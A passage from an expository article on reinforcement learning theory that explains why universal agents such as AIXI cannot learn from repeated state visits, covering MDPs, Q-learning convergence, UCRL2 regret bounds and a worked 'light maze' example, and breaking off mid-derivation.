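# Why universal agents cannot learn by revisiting states

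## Agents, percepts, histories and states

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how an agent can learn to act well by trial and error, guided only by a numerical reward. Most of its methods depend on meeting the same situation many times and recording how each action turned out. An agent meant for almost any environment has only the full record of its own past to go by. That record grows at every step, so the agent is never in the same situation twice and needs another way to learn from experience.

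### The interaction loop

An agent and an environment take turns. At each time step t, the agent chooses an action aₜ, and the environment returns a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation oₜ and a reward rₜ. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), is the source of most of the definitions below and gives the example of a robot. The robot's actions move motors and send data packets, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes either from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal. Discrete time steps are reasonable even for a machine in the physical world, because the robot's electronics run at fixed frequencies.

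The history is the complete sequence of actions and percepts so far, h = a₁e₁a₂e₂…aₜ₋₁eₜ₋₁. A policy π maps every possible history to a probability distribution over the next action, and the theory mostly treats the agent and its policy as the same thing. An environment ν maps every history and action to a probability distribution over the next percept, written ν(eₜ | h, aₜ). Together, the policy and environment determine the probability of any history, which is the product of the probabilities of each action under the policy and each percept under the environment.

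This definition doesn't limit how far back the environment's memory can reach, so the percept at step one million may depend on the first action. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026), which uses the same definition for systems that companies have already deployed, mentions recommendation systems, which change their users' preferences when they keep suggesting a certain kind of content. The response to today's suggestion therefore depends on a long run of earlier ones.

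General reinforcement learning uses this definition and lets the next percept depend on the whole history. A universal agent is designed to learn to act well in a very large class of such environments, typically all the computable ones. The best-known example, AIXI, comes from Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter describe the field as an attempt to find out what optimal behaviour is under as few assumptions about the environment as possible. They stress that its agents are models of rational behaviour and are not claimed to be efficient.

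### Value, horizon and asymptotic optimality

The agent's goal is to collect reward over the long run. An endless sum of rewards can be infinite, so the theory weights the reward at step k by a discount factor γₖ and requires that all these weights add up to a finite number. Write Γₜ for the sum of the weights from step t onwards. The value of a policy π after history h is then

V(π, h) = E[γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂rₜ₊₂ + … | h] / Γₜ,

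where E is the average over all the futures that the policy and the true environment, μ, can produce after h. Leike scales rewards to lie between 0 and 1. Dividing by Γₜ then keeps the value between 0 and 1 as well, however late the step.

The optimal value V\*(h) is the highest value that any policy can achieve after h, and an optimal policy is one that achieves it after every history. An optimal policy exists if rewards are bounded and the action and percept sets are finite.

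Values satisfy a recursion called the Bellman equation. The value after a history h is the average, over the possible next actions and percepts, of the immediate reward plus the value after h is extended by that action and percept, each multiplied by its discount weight. Many standard algorithms use an equation of this kind. In the general setting, it relates the value after a history only to the values after longer histories, so it never returns to a history that has already occurred.

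The effective horizon is how far ahead an agent has to look for a chosen tolerance ε. It is the smallest number of steps k for which Γₜ₊ₖ/Γₜ ≤ ε. If the agent ignores everything beyond that point, its estimate of the value is off by at most ε. The usual discount is geometric, γₖ = γᵏ for a constant γ below 1, and it makes the effective horizon the same at every step. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the horizon is 459 steps. Other discounts make the horizon grow over time. With weights 1/k² and the same ε, it is roughly 99 times the current step number, so an agent at step 1,000 has to consider about 99,000 further steps. An exploratory experiment that is too short for the horizon can miss a reward that comes late.

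All of this describes what is optimal in one known environment. In the learning problem, the true environment could be any member of a class, and the goal is to find a single policy that earns as much expected reward as possible in whichever one it is. Leike deliberately leaves open how much reward an agent may give up in one environment to gain more in another.

Asymptotic optimality is one attempt to make it precise. A policy is asymptotically optimal in a class of environments if, for every environment μ in the class,

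V\*(h) − V(π, h) → 0 as the history h grows,

where h is the history that π itself produces in μ. Leike notes that researchers usually mean this property when they say that Q-learning, a standard algorithm for much simpler environments, converges.

The arrow can stand for several kinds of convergence. In the strong version, the gap goes to zero with probability 1. In the weak version, only the gap's average over time must go to zero, so the agent may forever make detours that lose a lot of reward, as long as they become rare enough. Convergence in mean requires the expected gap to go to zero. The strong version implies the other two, but neither of those implies the other.

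The property is weaker than its name suggests, for two reasons. Its definition sets no rate, so an agent may behave badly for a trillion steps and still qualify. The definition also compares policies only from the point the agent's own history has reached. If an early mistake leaves the agent where every policy earns nothing, the best available value is 0 and the agent achieves it. Even so, not every agent has the property. *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence* (Ryabko and Hutter, 2006) studies a closely related goal, the best possible long-run reward in an unknown member of a countable family of environments. Its proof that some agent attains this goal requires conditions on the family.

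### Markov, partially observable and ergodic environments

Most of the literature deals with a far smaller class of environments. In a Markov decision process (MDP), a model that came out of operations research in the 1950s, the next percept depends only on the last observation and the current action:

ν(eₜ | h, aₜ) = ν(eₜ | oₜ₋₁, aₜ).

The rest of the history does not affect the prediction, so people call the observations of an MDP its states. Games for the Atari 2600 console, long a popular test for learning algorithms, are mostly MDPs if one treats the last four screen frames as a single observation. (One frame shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving.) The multi-armed bandit is an MDP with a single state, like a row of slot machines whose payouts depend only on which lever the player has just pulled.

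Leike objects that an MDP requires the agent to be more powerful than its environment. A learning agent is not Markov, because what it does next depends on what it has experienced. An environment that contains a second learner is therefore generally not an MDP, unless the first agent can observe everything the second has learned.

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) keeps the Markov condition but hides the states from the agent, which receives only percepts. It has a set of states, an initial state, a probability for each move from state to state under each action, and a probability for each percept in each state. An agent in such an environment needs memory. Leike gives the example of a shopper at the supermarket, who has to remember what is missing at home because nothing in the shop shows it.

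A POMDP can represent any environment if its set of states may be infinite, because the set of all histories can serve as the set of states. A history and an action together determine the probabilities of the next percept, and therefore of the next history, so the Markov condition holds trivially. Leike uses this construction to make the definition cover every environment. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds a similar object from a POMDP and calls it a history MDP. The Markov condition alone therefore excludes no environment. An ordinary finite MDP is restrictive because its Markov states must be few and observable to the agent.

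The field uses the word "state" loosely, to refer to an observation, a hidden condition of the world, or an entire history. In the broadest sense, a state is a summary of the situation. It is Markov if, given the summary and the action, the rest of the history does not improve the prediction of what follows. A summary can be useful without being Markov. In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Bowling and Elelimy (2025) let the agent sort all possible histories into a finite number of classes and call each class a state, but warn that nothing guarantees these states are Markov.

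A further restriction is that the agent can return to states it has left. An MDP or POMDP is ergodic if, whatever policy the agent follows, the expected number of steps from any state to any other is finite. It is weakly communicating if, for any two states, at least one policy gets from the first to the second in finite expected time. For example, suppose a building has two rooms with an unlocked door between them. An agent that never walks through the door stays in one room forever, so the building is not ergodic, but it is weakly communicating because the agent could walk through. If one of the rooms has a cliff, the building is neither, because an agent that falls off cannot get back.

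Either condition rules out traps, which are situations with low reward from which no later action can recover, such as when a robot has driven off a cliff. Games avoid traps almost by design, since a player who loses an Atari game can start again. Bowling and Elelimy observe that most benchmarks in the field are episodic in this way, and they think this has led researchers to treat a return to the start as a normal feature of environments.

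Leike collects the usual assumptions in a table of four, and general reinforcement learning gives up three of them.

| Assumption | What it means | In general reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Full observability | The agent needs no memory to act optimally | Dropped |
| Finitely many states | The environment has only a finite number of states | Dropped |
| Ergodicity | The agent can recover from any mistake | Dropped |
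| Computability | An algorithm can calculate the environment's probabilities | Kept |

Each of the three dropped assumptions supports learning by repetition. Without full observability, two moments that look identical may require different actions. Without a finite set of states, the agent can keep encountering new ones indefinitely, and without ergodicity, it may be unable to return to a state it has left.

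The remaining assumption, that the environment is computable, is mild, since it is hard to think of a practical problem that violates it. Leike needs it only for results about what agents can compute and about several agents in one environment, and defends it by arguing that current theories of quantum mechanics and general relativity are computable and that a finite volume with finite energy can hold only a finite amount of information. But the assumption does little to help an agent learn, because there are infinitely many computable environments and a computable environment need not repeat itself.

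Besides the assumptions in the table, Leike's thesis relies on bounded rewards, finite sets of actions and percepts, and a true environment that belongs to a known countable class. Leike also treats the agent as separate from its environment, so that the two affect each other only through actions and percepts. He concedes that this idealisation is accurate for a chess program but often false of real agents, whose hardware is part of the world they act in.

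### The light maze

The light maze is a small environment that illustrates these distinctions. Each trial begins with a light that is red or green with equal probability. The agent then takes three steps through a corridor, where every step looks the same grey and offers no choice. At the end it chooses between two doors. The left door is correct after a red light, and the right door is correct after a green one. The correct door gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, the other door gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.1, and otherwise the reward is 0. A new trial then begins, and this continues forever.

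The agent's observations are red, green, grey and the view of the doors, which looks the same in every trial. Its reward is 0 at every step except the one right after it chooses a door, when it may be 1. At the start, the agent does not know the rule, the probabilities, or that its experience is divided into trials. It receives a single stream: red, grey, grey, grey, doors, then perhaps a reward of 1 together with a green light, then grey again.

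The maze violates only one of the four assumptions in Leike's table, full observability. About a dozen hidden states describe it completely, no choice of door prevents the agent from reaching anything later, and a very short program can calculate all its probabilities. The maze is difficult because the doors look the same after a red light as after a green one, and the light that indicates the better door appeared four steps earlier. The rewards are also noisy, since even the door that fits the rule gives no reward one time in ten.

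## What repeated visits do in standard reinforcement learning

The light maze becomes an ordinary MDP if the agent's state includes the colour of the last light. It then has ten states, one for each combination of two colours and five positions in a trial, so the doors after a red light are a different state from the doors after a green one. Standard algorithms learn such an environment by keeping separate statistics for each state-action pair and updating them whenever the agent visits that pair. Q-learning uses the visits to improve a table of values directly. Model-based algorithms use them to estimate the environment's probabilities, then plan with the estimates.

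### Q-learning

Watkins introduced Q-learning in his 1989 doctoral thesis. For each state s and action a, the algorithm stores a number Q(s, a), which estimates the total discounted reward the agent will collect if it takes a in s and acts optimally from then on. This total is not divided by Γₜ, so with rewards between 0 and 1 it can be as large as 1/(1 − γ). An agent that has the correct values, written Q\*(s, a), can act optimally by choosing the action with the highest value in its current state.

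The entries can start at any values. At each step the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r, arrives in state s′, and changes a single entry:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) · old Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, b)],

where the maximum is over all actions b available in s′. The bracket is a new sample of what the action is worth: the reward it just brought, plus the discounted value of the next state according to the current table. The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves towards this sample.

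Suppose that γ is 0.9, that every entry in the light maze starts at 0, and that the agent sees a red light, opens the left door and receives a reward of 1. With α = 1/2, the entry for the left door after red rises to 0.5. The corridor entries stay at 0 because the agent updated them before it reached the door. In the second red trial, the entry for the last corridor step rises. Each later red trial raises the entry one step further back, reaching the red light in the fifth. If learning succeeds, the entry after red settles at about 2.2 for the left door and about 1.4 for the right. The difference is 0.8, which equals the difference in their chances of giving a reward, because both doors lead to the same next trial.

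Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that learning does succeed under certain conditions. The environment must be a finite MDP with bounded rewards. For every pair of state and action, the step sizes α₁, α₂, α₃, … that the agent uses on its successive visits to that pair must satisfy

α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … = ∞ and α₁² + α₂² + α₃² + … < ∞.

Then, with probability 1, every entry Q(s, a) converges to Q\*(s, a). The infinite sum lets an entry move as far as necessary from a bad starting value. The finite sum of squares makes the later steps small enough for the noise to average out. A step size of 1/(i + 1) on the i-th visit satisfies both conditions and makes the entry a plain average of its starting value and all the samples so far. A constant step size violates the condition on the squares, so the entry may fluctuate forever.

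Since every step size is below 1, the step sizes for each action in each state can sum to infinity only if the agent tries that action there infinitely often. Watkins and Dayan call this the most important condition of their theorem. They accept that it is a strong requirement but argue that in a random environment, no method could guarantee an optimal policy with fewer trials. Any finite run of results from an action may be unrepresentative.

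Their proof turns the agent's experience into a card game. Each card records the state, action, reward, next state and step size from one step of experience. The cards form a stack with the latest on top and the starting values of the table at the bottom. To take action a in state s, a player searches down the stack for a card with that state and action, then flips a coin that lands heads with probability α, the step size on the card. On heads, the player collects the reward on the card, moves to its next state and continues with only the cards below. On tails, the player keeps searching. A player who reaches the bottom receives the starting value of Q(s, a), and the game ends.

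The coin flips reproduce the update rule, so after any number of steps the agent's table contains the exact optimal values for this game. The proof needs unlimited visits to show that the game comes to resemble the real environment. The probability that a player misses every card for a state-action pair and receives the starting value is (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)(1 − α₃)…, which goes to zero if the step sizes have an infinite sum. With step sizes of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, it is still 1/4 after three visits. If the agent never tries that action in that state again, the arbitrary starting value makes up a quarter of the estimate forever. The rewards and next states on the cards must also average out to the true ones, which takes an unlimited number of independent samples with the same mean.

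The condition covers every pair because each update uses the table's value for the next state, so a wrong entry for one state can distort the entries for all the states that lead to it.

The steps don't have to follow one another in time, so the theorem would also hold for an agent that someone placed in a new state before each action. For an agent that has to reach states through its own actions, lecture notes with the same title, *Q-Learning*, replace the condition with a requirement that the exploration policy spend a positive fraction of the agent's time on every state-action pair in the long run. The theorem also requires a separate table entry for each pair, and Watkins showed in his thesis that other representations may not converge correctly. The theorem doesn't give a rate of convergence.

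### Counting transitions and acting optimistically

An agent that remembers its experience can reuse it. Watkins and Dayan point out that if the agent replays old experience indefinitely, Q-learning converges to the actions that would be optimal if the frequencies observed so far were the true probabilities. Model-based methods compute these actions directly. They estimate the probability of moving from s to s′ under action a as the fraction of times that taking a in s has led to s′, and then find the best policy for the estimated MDP. Researchers call this certainty equivalence because the agent treats its estimates as certain. *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL* (Kalyanakrishnan, Shah and Guguloth, 2025) analyses it for an agent with a simulator that returns a sample for any state-action pair on request.

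Without a simulator, certainty equivalence can go permanently wrong. Suppose that after its first red light the agent opens the left door and gets nothing, and after its second it opens the right door and gets 1. Each result has a probability of one in ten. The agent now estimates a payoff of 0 for the left door and 1 for the right. Later failures will lower the right door's average, but never to 0, so the agent never opens the left door after red again and never discovers its mistake.

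The standard remedy is to put a confidence interval around each estimate and act optimistically within it. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, do this in an algorithm called UCRL2, which repeats four steps:

1. For each pair, take the number of visits so far, N, the average reward and the frequency of each next state.
2. Keep every MDP whose average rewards lie within √(7 log(2SAt/δ) / 2N) of the observed ones and whose next-state probabilities differ from the observed frequencies by at most √(14 S log(2At/δ) / N) in total. Here S is the number of states, A the number of actions, t the current step and δ the permitted probability of failure. For a pair the agent has not visited, N counts as 1.
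3. Among these plausible MDPs, find the one that allows the highest average reward, and a policy that is nearly optimal in it.
4. Follow this policy until the visits to some pair since step 1 equal all the earlier visits to it, then start again.

Both widths shrink in proportion to 1/√N, so halving an interval takes four times as many visits. If the optimistic MDP is accurate, the agent earns nearly the highest possible reward. Otherwise, it spends time on pairs with wide intervals, which narrows them. The unlucky agent in the maze would return to the left door, because after a single visit the interval still includes a high payoff.

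Jaksch and colleagues measure performance by regret, the reward that the best policy would earn on average over T steps minus what the learner actually earns in those steps. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of UCRL2 satisfies

regret ≤ 34 · D · S · √(A · T · log(T/δ)).

D is the diameter of the MDP, which is the largest expected number of steps that the fastest policy needs to get from one state to another, over all ordered pairs of states. Because the bound grows with √T, the average regret per step goes to zero.

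The formula follows from the intervals. At a pair with N earlier visits, the error in the next-state probabilities is of order √(S/N). Each unit of error reduces the reward by at most about D, since the agent could reach a better state from any state in D steps on average. Adding 1/√N over all visits to all SA pairs gives a sum of order √(SAT). The product of D, √S and √(SAT) is DS√(AT), and the logarithm comes from requiring that the intervals hold throughout the run.

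Leike cites this bound as a result for ergodic MDPs, but the theorem requires only a finite diameter. Leike calls MDPs with this weaker property weakly communicating, and Jaksch and colleagues call them communicating. They also prove that for any algorithm there is an MDP on which its expected regret is at least 0.015 · √(DSAT), provided that there are at least ten states and ten actions, D is not too small and T is at least DSA. Apart from constants and the logarithm, the upper bound is larger than this lower bound by a factor of √(DS).

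### How many visits the light maze takes

In the light maze the agent has four payoff probabilities to learn, one for each door after each colour. By Hoeffding's inequality, after n independent samples from the same distribution, the observed frequency lies within √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)) of the true probability, with probability at least 1 − δ. For this bound to guarantee an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, n must be at least ln(40)/0.02 = 184.4, so the agent needs 185 visits to each pair of colour and door.

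In each trial, the agent visits one of the four pairs. It needs at least 740 trials, or 3,700 steps, to visit each pair 185 times, and usually a few more because the colours arrive at random. To be 95% confident in all four estimates at once, it needs 254 visits to each pair. If the state also included the colours of the previous ten lights, there would be 1,024 times as many pairs, although those colours don't affect the payoffs.

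Choosing the right door takes far less data than estimating its payoff precisely. The two payoffs differ by 0.8, so the ranking is correct as long as both estimates are off by less than 0.4, which 14 visits to each door after a given colour ensure with 95% confidence. The general guarantee for UCRL2 requires far more steps. The maze has a diameter of 14, since getting from a green light to the doors after a red one takes 14 steps on average. With ten states and two actions, the bound of Jaksch and colleagues guarantees an average regret below 0.01 per step, with 95% confidence, only after about 30 trillion steps. The number is so large because the bound covers every MDP of that size and diameter, including some that are much harder than the maze. Such bounds are more useful for showing how learning time grows with the size of the problem than for predicting it in a particular environment.

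### Sample complexity and the best tabular bounds

Regret adds up losses, whereas sample complexity counts the steps at which the agent is more than a margin ε below optimal. Lattimore and Hutter (2012), in *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, study a variant of UCRL2 for discounted rewards. They show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of such steps is at most of order

SA / (ε² (1 − γ)³) · log(1/δ),

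ignoring further logarithmic factors. The factor SA is there because each pair needs its own samples, and 1/ε² because a margin half as large takes four times as many. The power of 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps that matter to a discounted agent, reflects the way a small error in one probability affects rewards far into the future. The proof assumes that each pair has at most two possible next states. Without that assumption, the authors' bound grows by another factor of about S.

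Part of their improvement comes from a better confidence interval. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, a probability near 1/2, while Bernstein's inequality uses the actual variance, which is lower for probabilities near 0 or 1. This reduces the exponent of 1/(1 − γ) from 4 to 3, a factor of 100 when γ is 0.99. In the light maze, the Bernstein interval in their algorithm would need about 110 visits instead of 185 for a door that gives a reward with probability 0.9.

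Lattimore and Hutter also prove a lower bound of the same form, c₁ · SA / (ε² (1 − γ)³) · log(c₂/δ), where c₁ and c₂ are constants. For any policy, including one that uses its whole history, there is an MDP in which the number of bad steps is at least this large with probability at least δ. In one state of their example, all actions but one lead to reward or punishment with equal probability, and the remaining action has slightly better odds of reward. The process keeps returning to that state, so the agent can try each action as many times as it needs. It still needs on the order of 1/ε² attempts per action, because with fewer it could not tell the better odds from luck.

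Since then, researchers have settled most of the leading terms, the parts of the bounds that dominate when T is very large. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues show that, for an agent with a simulator, plain certainty equivalence matches the best known lower bound up to logarithmic factors when δ is small. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Reward* (2026), reviewing earlier work, puts the lowest possible worst-case regret at about √(H²SAT) for environments that restart every H steps. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an algorithm that matches the lower bound for any number of episodes.

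Earlier algorithms for this episodic setting matched it only after a long initial period, called the burn-in, and researchers now mostly work on shortening that period. *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (2026) removes episode length from the bound altogether. The leading term is √(SAK) for K episodes, the same as for a contextual bandit, a problem in which actions bring rewards but don't affect what comes next. But the bound has another term of order S⁸A³, which is about 800 million for an environment as small as the light maze, and nobody knows whether it can be avoided.

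In environments that never restart, the burn-in used to be far longer. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (Zamir, Zurek and Chen, 2026) replaces the diameter D with the span, the largest difference in total reward that the choice of starting state can make under optimal play. The span is never larger than D, and in the light maze it is only 0.72. The lowest possible worst-case regret is of order √(span · SAT). The only earlier efficient algorithm to reach this rate, published in 2024, does so once T exceeds span¹⁰ · S⁴⁰ · A²⁰. With ten states, two actions and a span of 1, that is about 10⁴⁶ steps. The new algorithm needs span² · S³ · A steps, or about 2,000 in the same example, ignoring constants and logarithms, and doesn't need to be given the span in advance. *Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL* (2025)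 had already removed the need to know the span for agents with a simulator.

*The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2025) shows that any consistently good learner must keep exploring the suboptimal parts of its environment, including actions that look inferior. The number of these visits grows logarithmically with time.

### Three services of a visit

These results rely on visits for three different things, and each depends on its own assumption about the environment.

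Each visit to a state provides another sample from a fixed distribution. Averages, confidence intervals and the last part of the Q-learning proof depend on this. It holds if the state is Markov and stationary, meaning that the same action in that state has the same outcome probabilities on every visit. If the agent in the light maze recorded only that it was at the doors, the average payoff of each door would settle at 0.5, and more visits would never reveal the rule.

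When an environment changes over time, old samples become misleading. Jaksch and colleagues consider an MDP that changes a limited number of times and have UCRL2 discard its counts and restart on a fixed schedule. Regret over T steps then grows as T^(2/3) instead of √T. For a million steps, that is 10,000 instead of 1,000, ignoring other factors. They also cite a result by Yu and colleagues that if an opponent sets the rewards in response to the learner's history, regret can grow in proportion to T, in which case the average loss per step doesn't shrink.

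Returning to a state also lets an agent try a different action there. An agent that opens the left door after a red light doesn't find out what reward the right door would have given. To find out, it has to wait for another red light, which takes two trials on average. This assumes recurrence, meaning that the agent is certain to return to the state. A simulator makes recurrence unnecessary because the agent can sample any state-action pair at any time. A finite number of states guarantees some recurrence, since in T steps an agent with SA pairs must visit at least one of them T/SA times or more. This bound doesn't determine which pair that is, and an agent may keep repeating one action in one part of its environment.

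Finally, an agent that can return to a state can recover from a mistake. Trying an unfamiliar action can lead to a bad part of the environment, and Jaksch and colleagues explain that the regret bound includes the diameter D because the way back may take up to D steps. Ergodicity guarantees a return whatever the agent does, while a finite diameter guarantees that at least one policy leads back. If there is no way back, the diameter is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Episodic tasks reset the agent after each episode, whatever it did. Dann and Brunskill (2015), in *Sample Complexity of Episodic Fixed-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of software that prepares students for an annual exam and gets a new student every year, however badly it taught the last one.

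Some guarantees don't require the agent to be able to return to earlier states. The sample-complexity bound of Lattimore and Hutter holds in every finite MDP that meets their condition on next states, whether or not the agent can undo its mistakes, because it compares the agent only with the best policy from the agent's current situation, as asymptotic optimality does. Zamir and colleagues describe a form of discounted regret that, for the same reason, needs no assumption about getting from state to state.

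## Why a universal agent's situation never recurs

Even the guarantees that don't require the agent to be able to return to earlier states weaken as the number of states grows. Hutter argued in 2000 that a universal agent is in a new state at every step, which would make these guarantees useless to it.

### Hutter's argument

Hutter made the argument in the paper that introduced AIXI, and repeated it more briefly in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (2000). Spelled out, it has four steps:

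1. A universal agent can't assume that its environment is Markov, so only the complete history is certain to contain everything relevant to what happens next. The history therefore has to serve as the state.
2. Every step adds an action and a percept to the history, so no history occurs twice.
3. Estimates that come from repeated visits require states that recur.
4. There is no obvious similarity relation, meaning a rule for deciding which histories are alike, that works in every environment. The agent therefore has no general way to merge histories into states that do recur.

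In Hutter's words, "Every state occurs at most once in the lifetime of the system."

Leike states more formally why the agent uses the complete history. The history is a sufficient statistic, a summary that loses nothing relevant to prediction, and in general reinforcement learning there is no simpler one. For any two histories h and h′, some computable environment gives a reward of 1 for going left after h and for going right after h′, and 0 for the opposite choices. An agent whose summary is the same for both histories has to behave the same way after both, so it loses reward after at least one of them. Any agent whose summary merges histories therefore loses reward in some computable environment. The same construction supports the fourth step, because a similarity relation that turns histories into states is a rule for merging them.

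When each state is a full history, the Markov condition holds trivially. So does stationarity, which the survey *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats as a separate assumption. But a history of 50 steps can occur only at step 51, so stationarity no longer gives the agent a second sample from the same distribution.

The possible histories form a tree that branches at every action and every percept. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that this tree has infinitely many nodes even if the percept set is finite, and that a single run of the agent follows just one path through it.

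Repeated games, in which the same players meet round after round, lead to the same difficulty. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), taking the history of play as the state preserves everything about the game but has no benefit, because the number of states grows exponentially. For example, when a single player faces the same choice in every round, the best policy is to take the best action every time. Yet there is a separate state for every possible record of earlier rounds, and a tabular learner would have to find the best action again in each one.

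Hutter stresses that none of this prevents an agent from planning. If the agent knows the environment's probabilities, and if its lifetime and its sets of actions and percepts are finite, it can in principle calculate the best action after any history by working backwards from the end of every possible future. But it loses what *How important are MDPs for AGI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes as the main benefit of a finite MDP, which is never having to evaluate the same plan twice. In a finite MDP, the agent can store the value of a state and reuse it whenever another plan leads there. A universal agent can't do this, because once two plans have led to different histories, all their later histories differ too. The post argues that this loss is small, because an advanced agent would have to avoid evaluating most plans even once.

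Hutter writes that things "dramatically change" when the agent doesn't know the probabilities. The agent then has to estimate them from experience, and each history provides at most one sample.

### Whether single percepts repeat

Hutter also claims that for a universal agent, even a single action or percept usually occurs only once. The four steps don't depend on this claim, since histories would be unique even if the agent saw the same image all day. But if it is true, an agent can't make tabular learning work by using its latest percept as the state.

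The claim depends on the sizes Hutter assumes. His agent is at least as complex as a human being, with a digital camera for input and a monitor for output. A typical action or percept takes 2¹⁶ bits to write down, and the agent lives for 2³² steps (about 4.3 billion). There are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible combinations of action and percept, so the agent's life is far too short for it to meet every percept.

Percepts can repeat often even when a vast number are possible. A camera that faces a blank wall could deliver the same few images for years. The number of repeats depends on how widely the actual percepts spread over the possible ones. If each step brings one of N equally likely percepts, independently of the others, the expected number of matching pairs in T steps is about T²/(2N). For T = 2³² and N = 2⁸⁰, this is about 1 in 131,000, so 80 bits of fresh noise in each image would make even one repeat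 unlikely. Hutter assumes that the world is noisy and that the noise grows in proportion to the length of the percepts. If noise made up only a hundredth of a 65,536-bit image, it would contribute about 655 bits.

Blundell, Uria and colleagues (2016) support this reading with a direct measurement in *Model-Free Episodic Control*. They built an agent that stores, for each state and action, the highest total reward that has ever followed. The agent's state is the current image, compressed into 64 numbers. They counted how often the agent found an exact match for its current state and action in memory.

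| Environment | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Q\*bert (Atari) | about 60% |
| Ms. Pac-Man (Atari) | about 50% |
| Space Invaders (Atari) | about 45% |
| Frostbite and River Raid (Atari) | about 10% each |
| Three levels of Labyrinth, a 3D environment | under 0.1% each |

All these images are 84 by 84 pixels in shades of grey. With 256 shades, that allows 2⁵⁶⁴⁴⁸ different images, a number of the kind Hutter had in mind, but the rate of repetition differs by a factor of at least 100. The Atari games are deterministic and begin from one of only thirty positions. Labyrinth is deterministic too, but the agent starts at a random place and faces a random direction in a much richer scene. (The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the agent's memory held a million entries per action for Atari and only a hundred thousand for Labyrinth.)

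Hutter's claim is therefore plausible for a camera in the physical world and false for some environments with an equally large percept space.

### Two tables that fail in the light maze

The light maze has only a handful of percepts, and they repeat constantly, but this doesn't help a learner that takes the last percept as its state. The doors look the same after either light, so the learner's estimate for each door settles at 0.5.

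More data only makes the learner's estimates more precise. By Hoeffding's inequality, after 18,445 tries of a door, its estimate is within 0.01 of 0.5 with 95% confidence. The learner earns 0.5 per trial on average, while an agent that remembers the light can earn 0.9.

Hasinoff (2003), in *Reinforcement Learning for Problems with Hidden State*, calls this perceptual aliasing, where several states of the environment produce the same observation but require different actions. Choosing at random sometimes helps. In one example from the paper, the best fixed action earns a reward of 1 once and −1 at every later step, while choosing between two actions with equal probability averages 0. In the light maze, choosing at random doesn't help, because the average reward is 0.5 whatever the probability of choosing each door.

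A longer window would solve this particular maze. If the agent uses its last five percepts as its state, that state always includes the light when the agent is at the doors. But the agent doesn't know in advance that five is enough. If the corridor had a hundred steps, the agent would need 102 percepts, and for any fixed window there is a maze whose corridor is too long. Hasinoff also notes that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of past observations in the window.

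The complete history always includes the light, however long the corridor is, but a learner that uses the complete history as its state fails because there are too many possible histories. Each trial has two possible colours, two doors and two possible rewards, which makes eight possible records. After ten trials, or 50 steps, there are 8¹⁰ (about 1.07 billion) possible histories, even without counting the next light, and the agent has visited only one of them.

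When Q-learning used only the position and the last light as its state, the first reward raised the table entry for the left door after red to 0.5, and later red trials spread that value back to the red light. With full histories as states, the first reward has the same effect, but in the second trial the agent reaches the doors with a longer history, whose two entries are both still 0. The agent never uses the updated entry, and the value never spreads back to the red light, because that would require another visit to the corridor with the same history. UCRL2, an optimistic algorithm that relies on confidence intervals, also fails. No history-action pair is ever visited more than once, so every interval for the average reward covers the whole range from 0 to 1 and never gives the agent a reason to prefer one door.

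Both learners end up averaging 0.5 per trial. The last-percept table merges histories that require different actions, while the full-history table has separate entries for histories that require the same action.

### Similarity relations that work in some places

Many methods fall between these two extremes because they treat some histories as alike. Hasinoff describes one of them, McCallum's nearest sequence memory, which stores the whole history and finds the past moments when the preceding steps matched the agent's most recent experience for the longest stretch. The agent then averages the values of each action at those moments. In the light maze this works well after a while, since the longest matches soon include the last light.

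The method assumes that recent experience matters most. Suppose the left door is correct when the current light has the same colour as the light a hundred trials earlier, and the right door is correct otherwise. The best matches agree with the present on the last few trials but are unrelated to it a hundred trials back, so their average is again about 0.5. There are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible records of a hundred trials, so the agent won't find a long enough match, even though the rule is short and an ordinary program could follow it.

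Blundell and colleagues use a different relation. When their agent meets a new state, it averages the values of the stored states whose 64 numbers are closest to the current ones. In the first level of Labyrinth, where almost no state repeats, the agent quickly learned to seek out apples this way, although a neural-network method eventually overtook it. They also explain that the relation can fail when changes in lighting, wall texture or a scrolling background make two images very different although the same action is right in both.

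Hutter's fourth step is therefore about universality. Useful similarity relations exist, but each works only in environments that fit it, so choosing one means assuming something about the environment. This raises the question of whether a cautious agent could avoid any such assumption.

### Why independent beliefs about histories learn nothing

It can't, and the proof takes only a few lines. For each history h and action a, let θ(h, a) stand for the unknown probabilities of the next percept. Suppose the agent begins with a prior over all these unknowns and treats them as independent. The prior is then a product with one factor for each pair of history and action:

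P(θ) = ∏ P(θ(h, a)).

The agent now takes t steps. Write hₖ for the history just before step k. Given θ and the agent's actions, the probability of the percepts it received is

θ(h₁, a₁)(e₁) · θ(h₂, a₂)(e₂) · … · θ(hₜ, aₜ)(eₜ),

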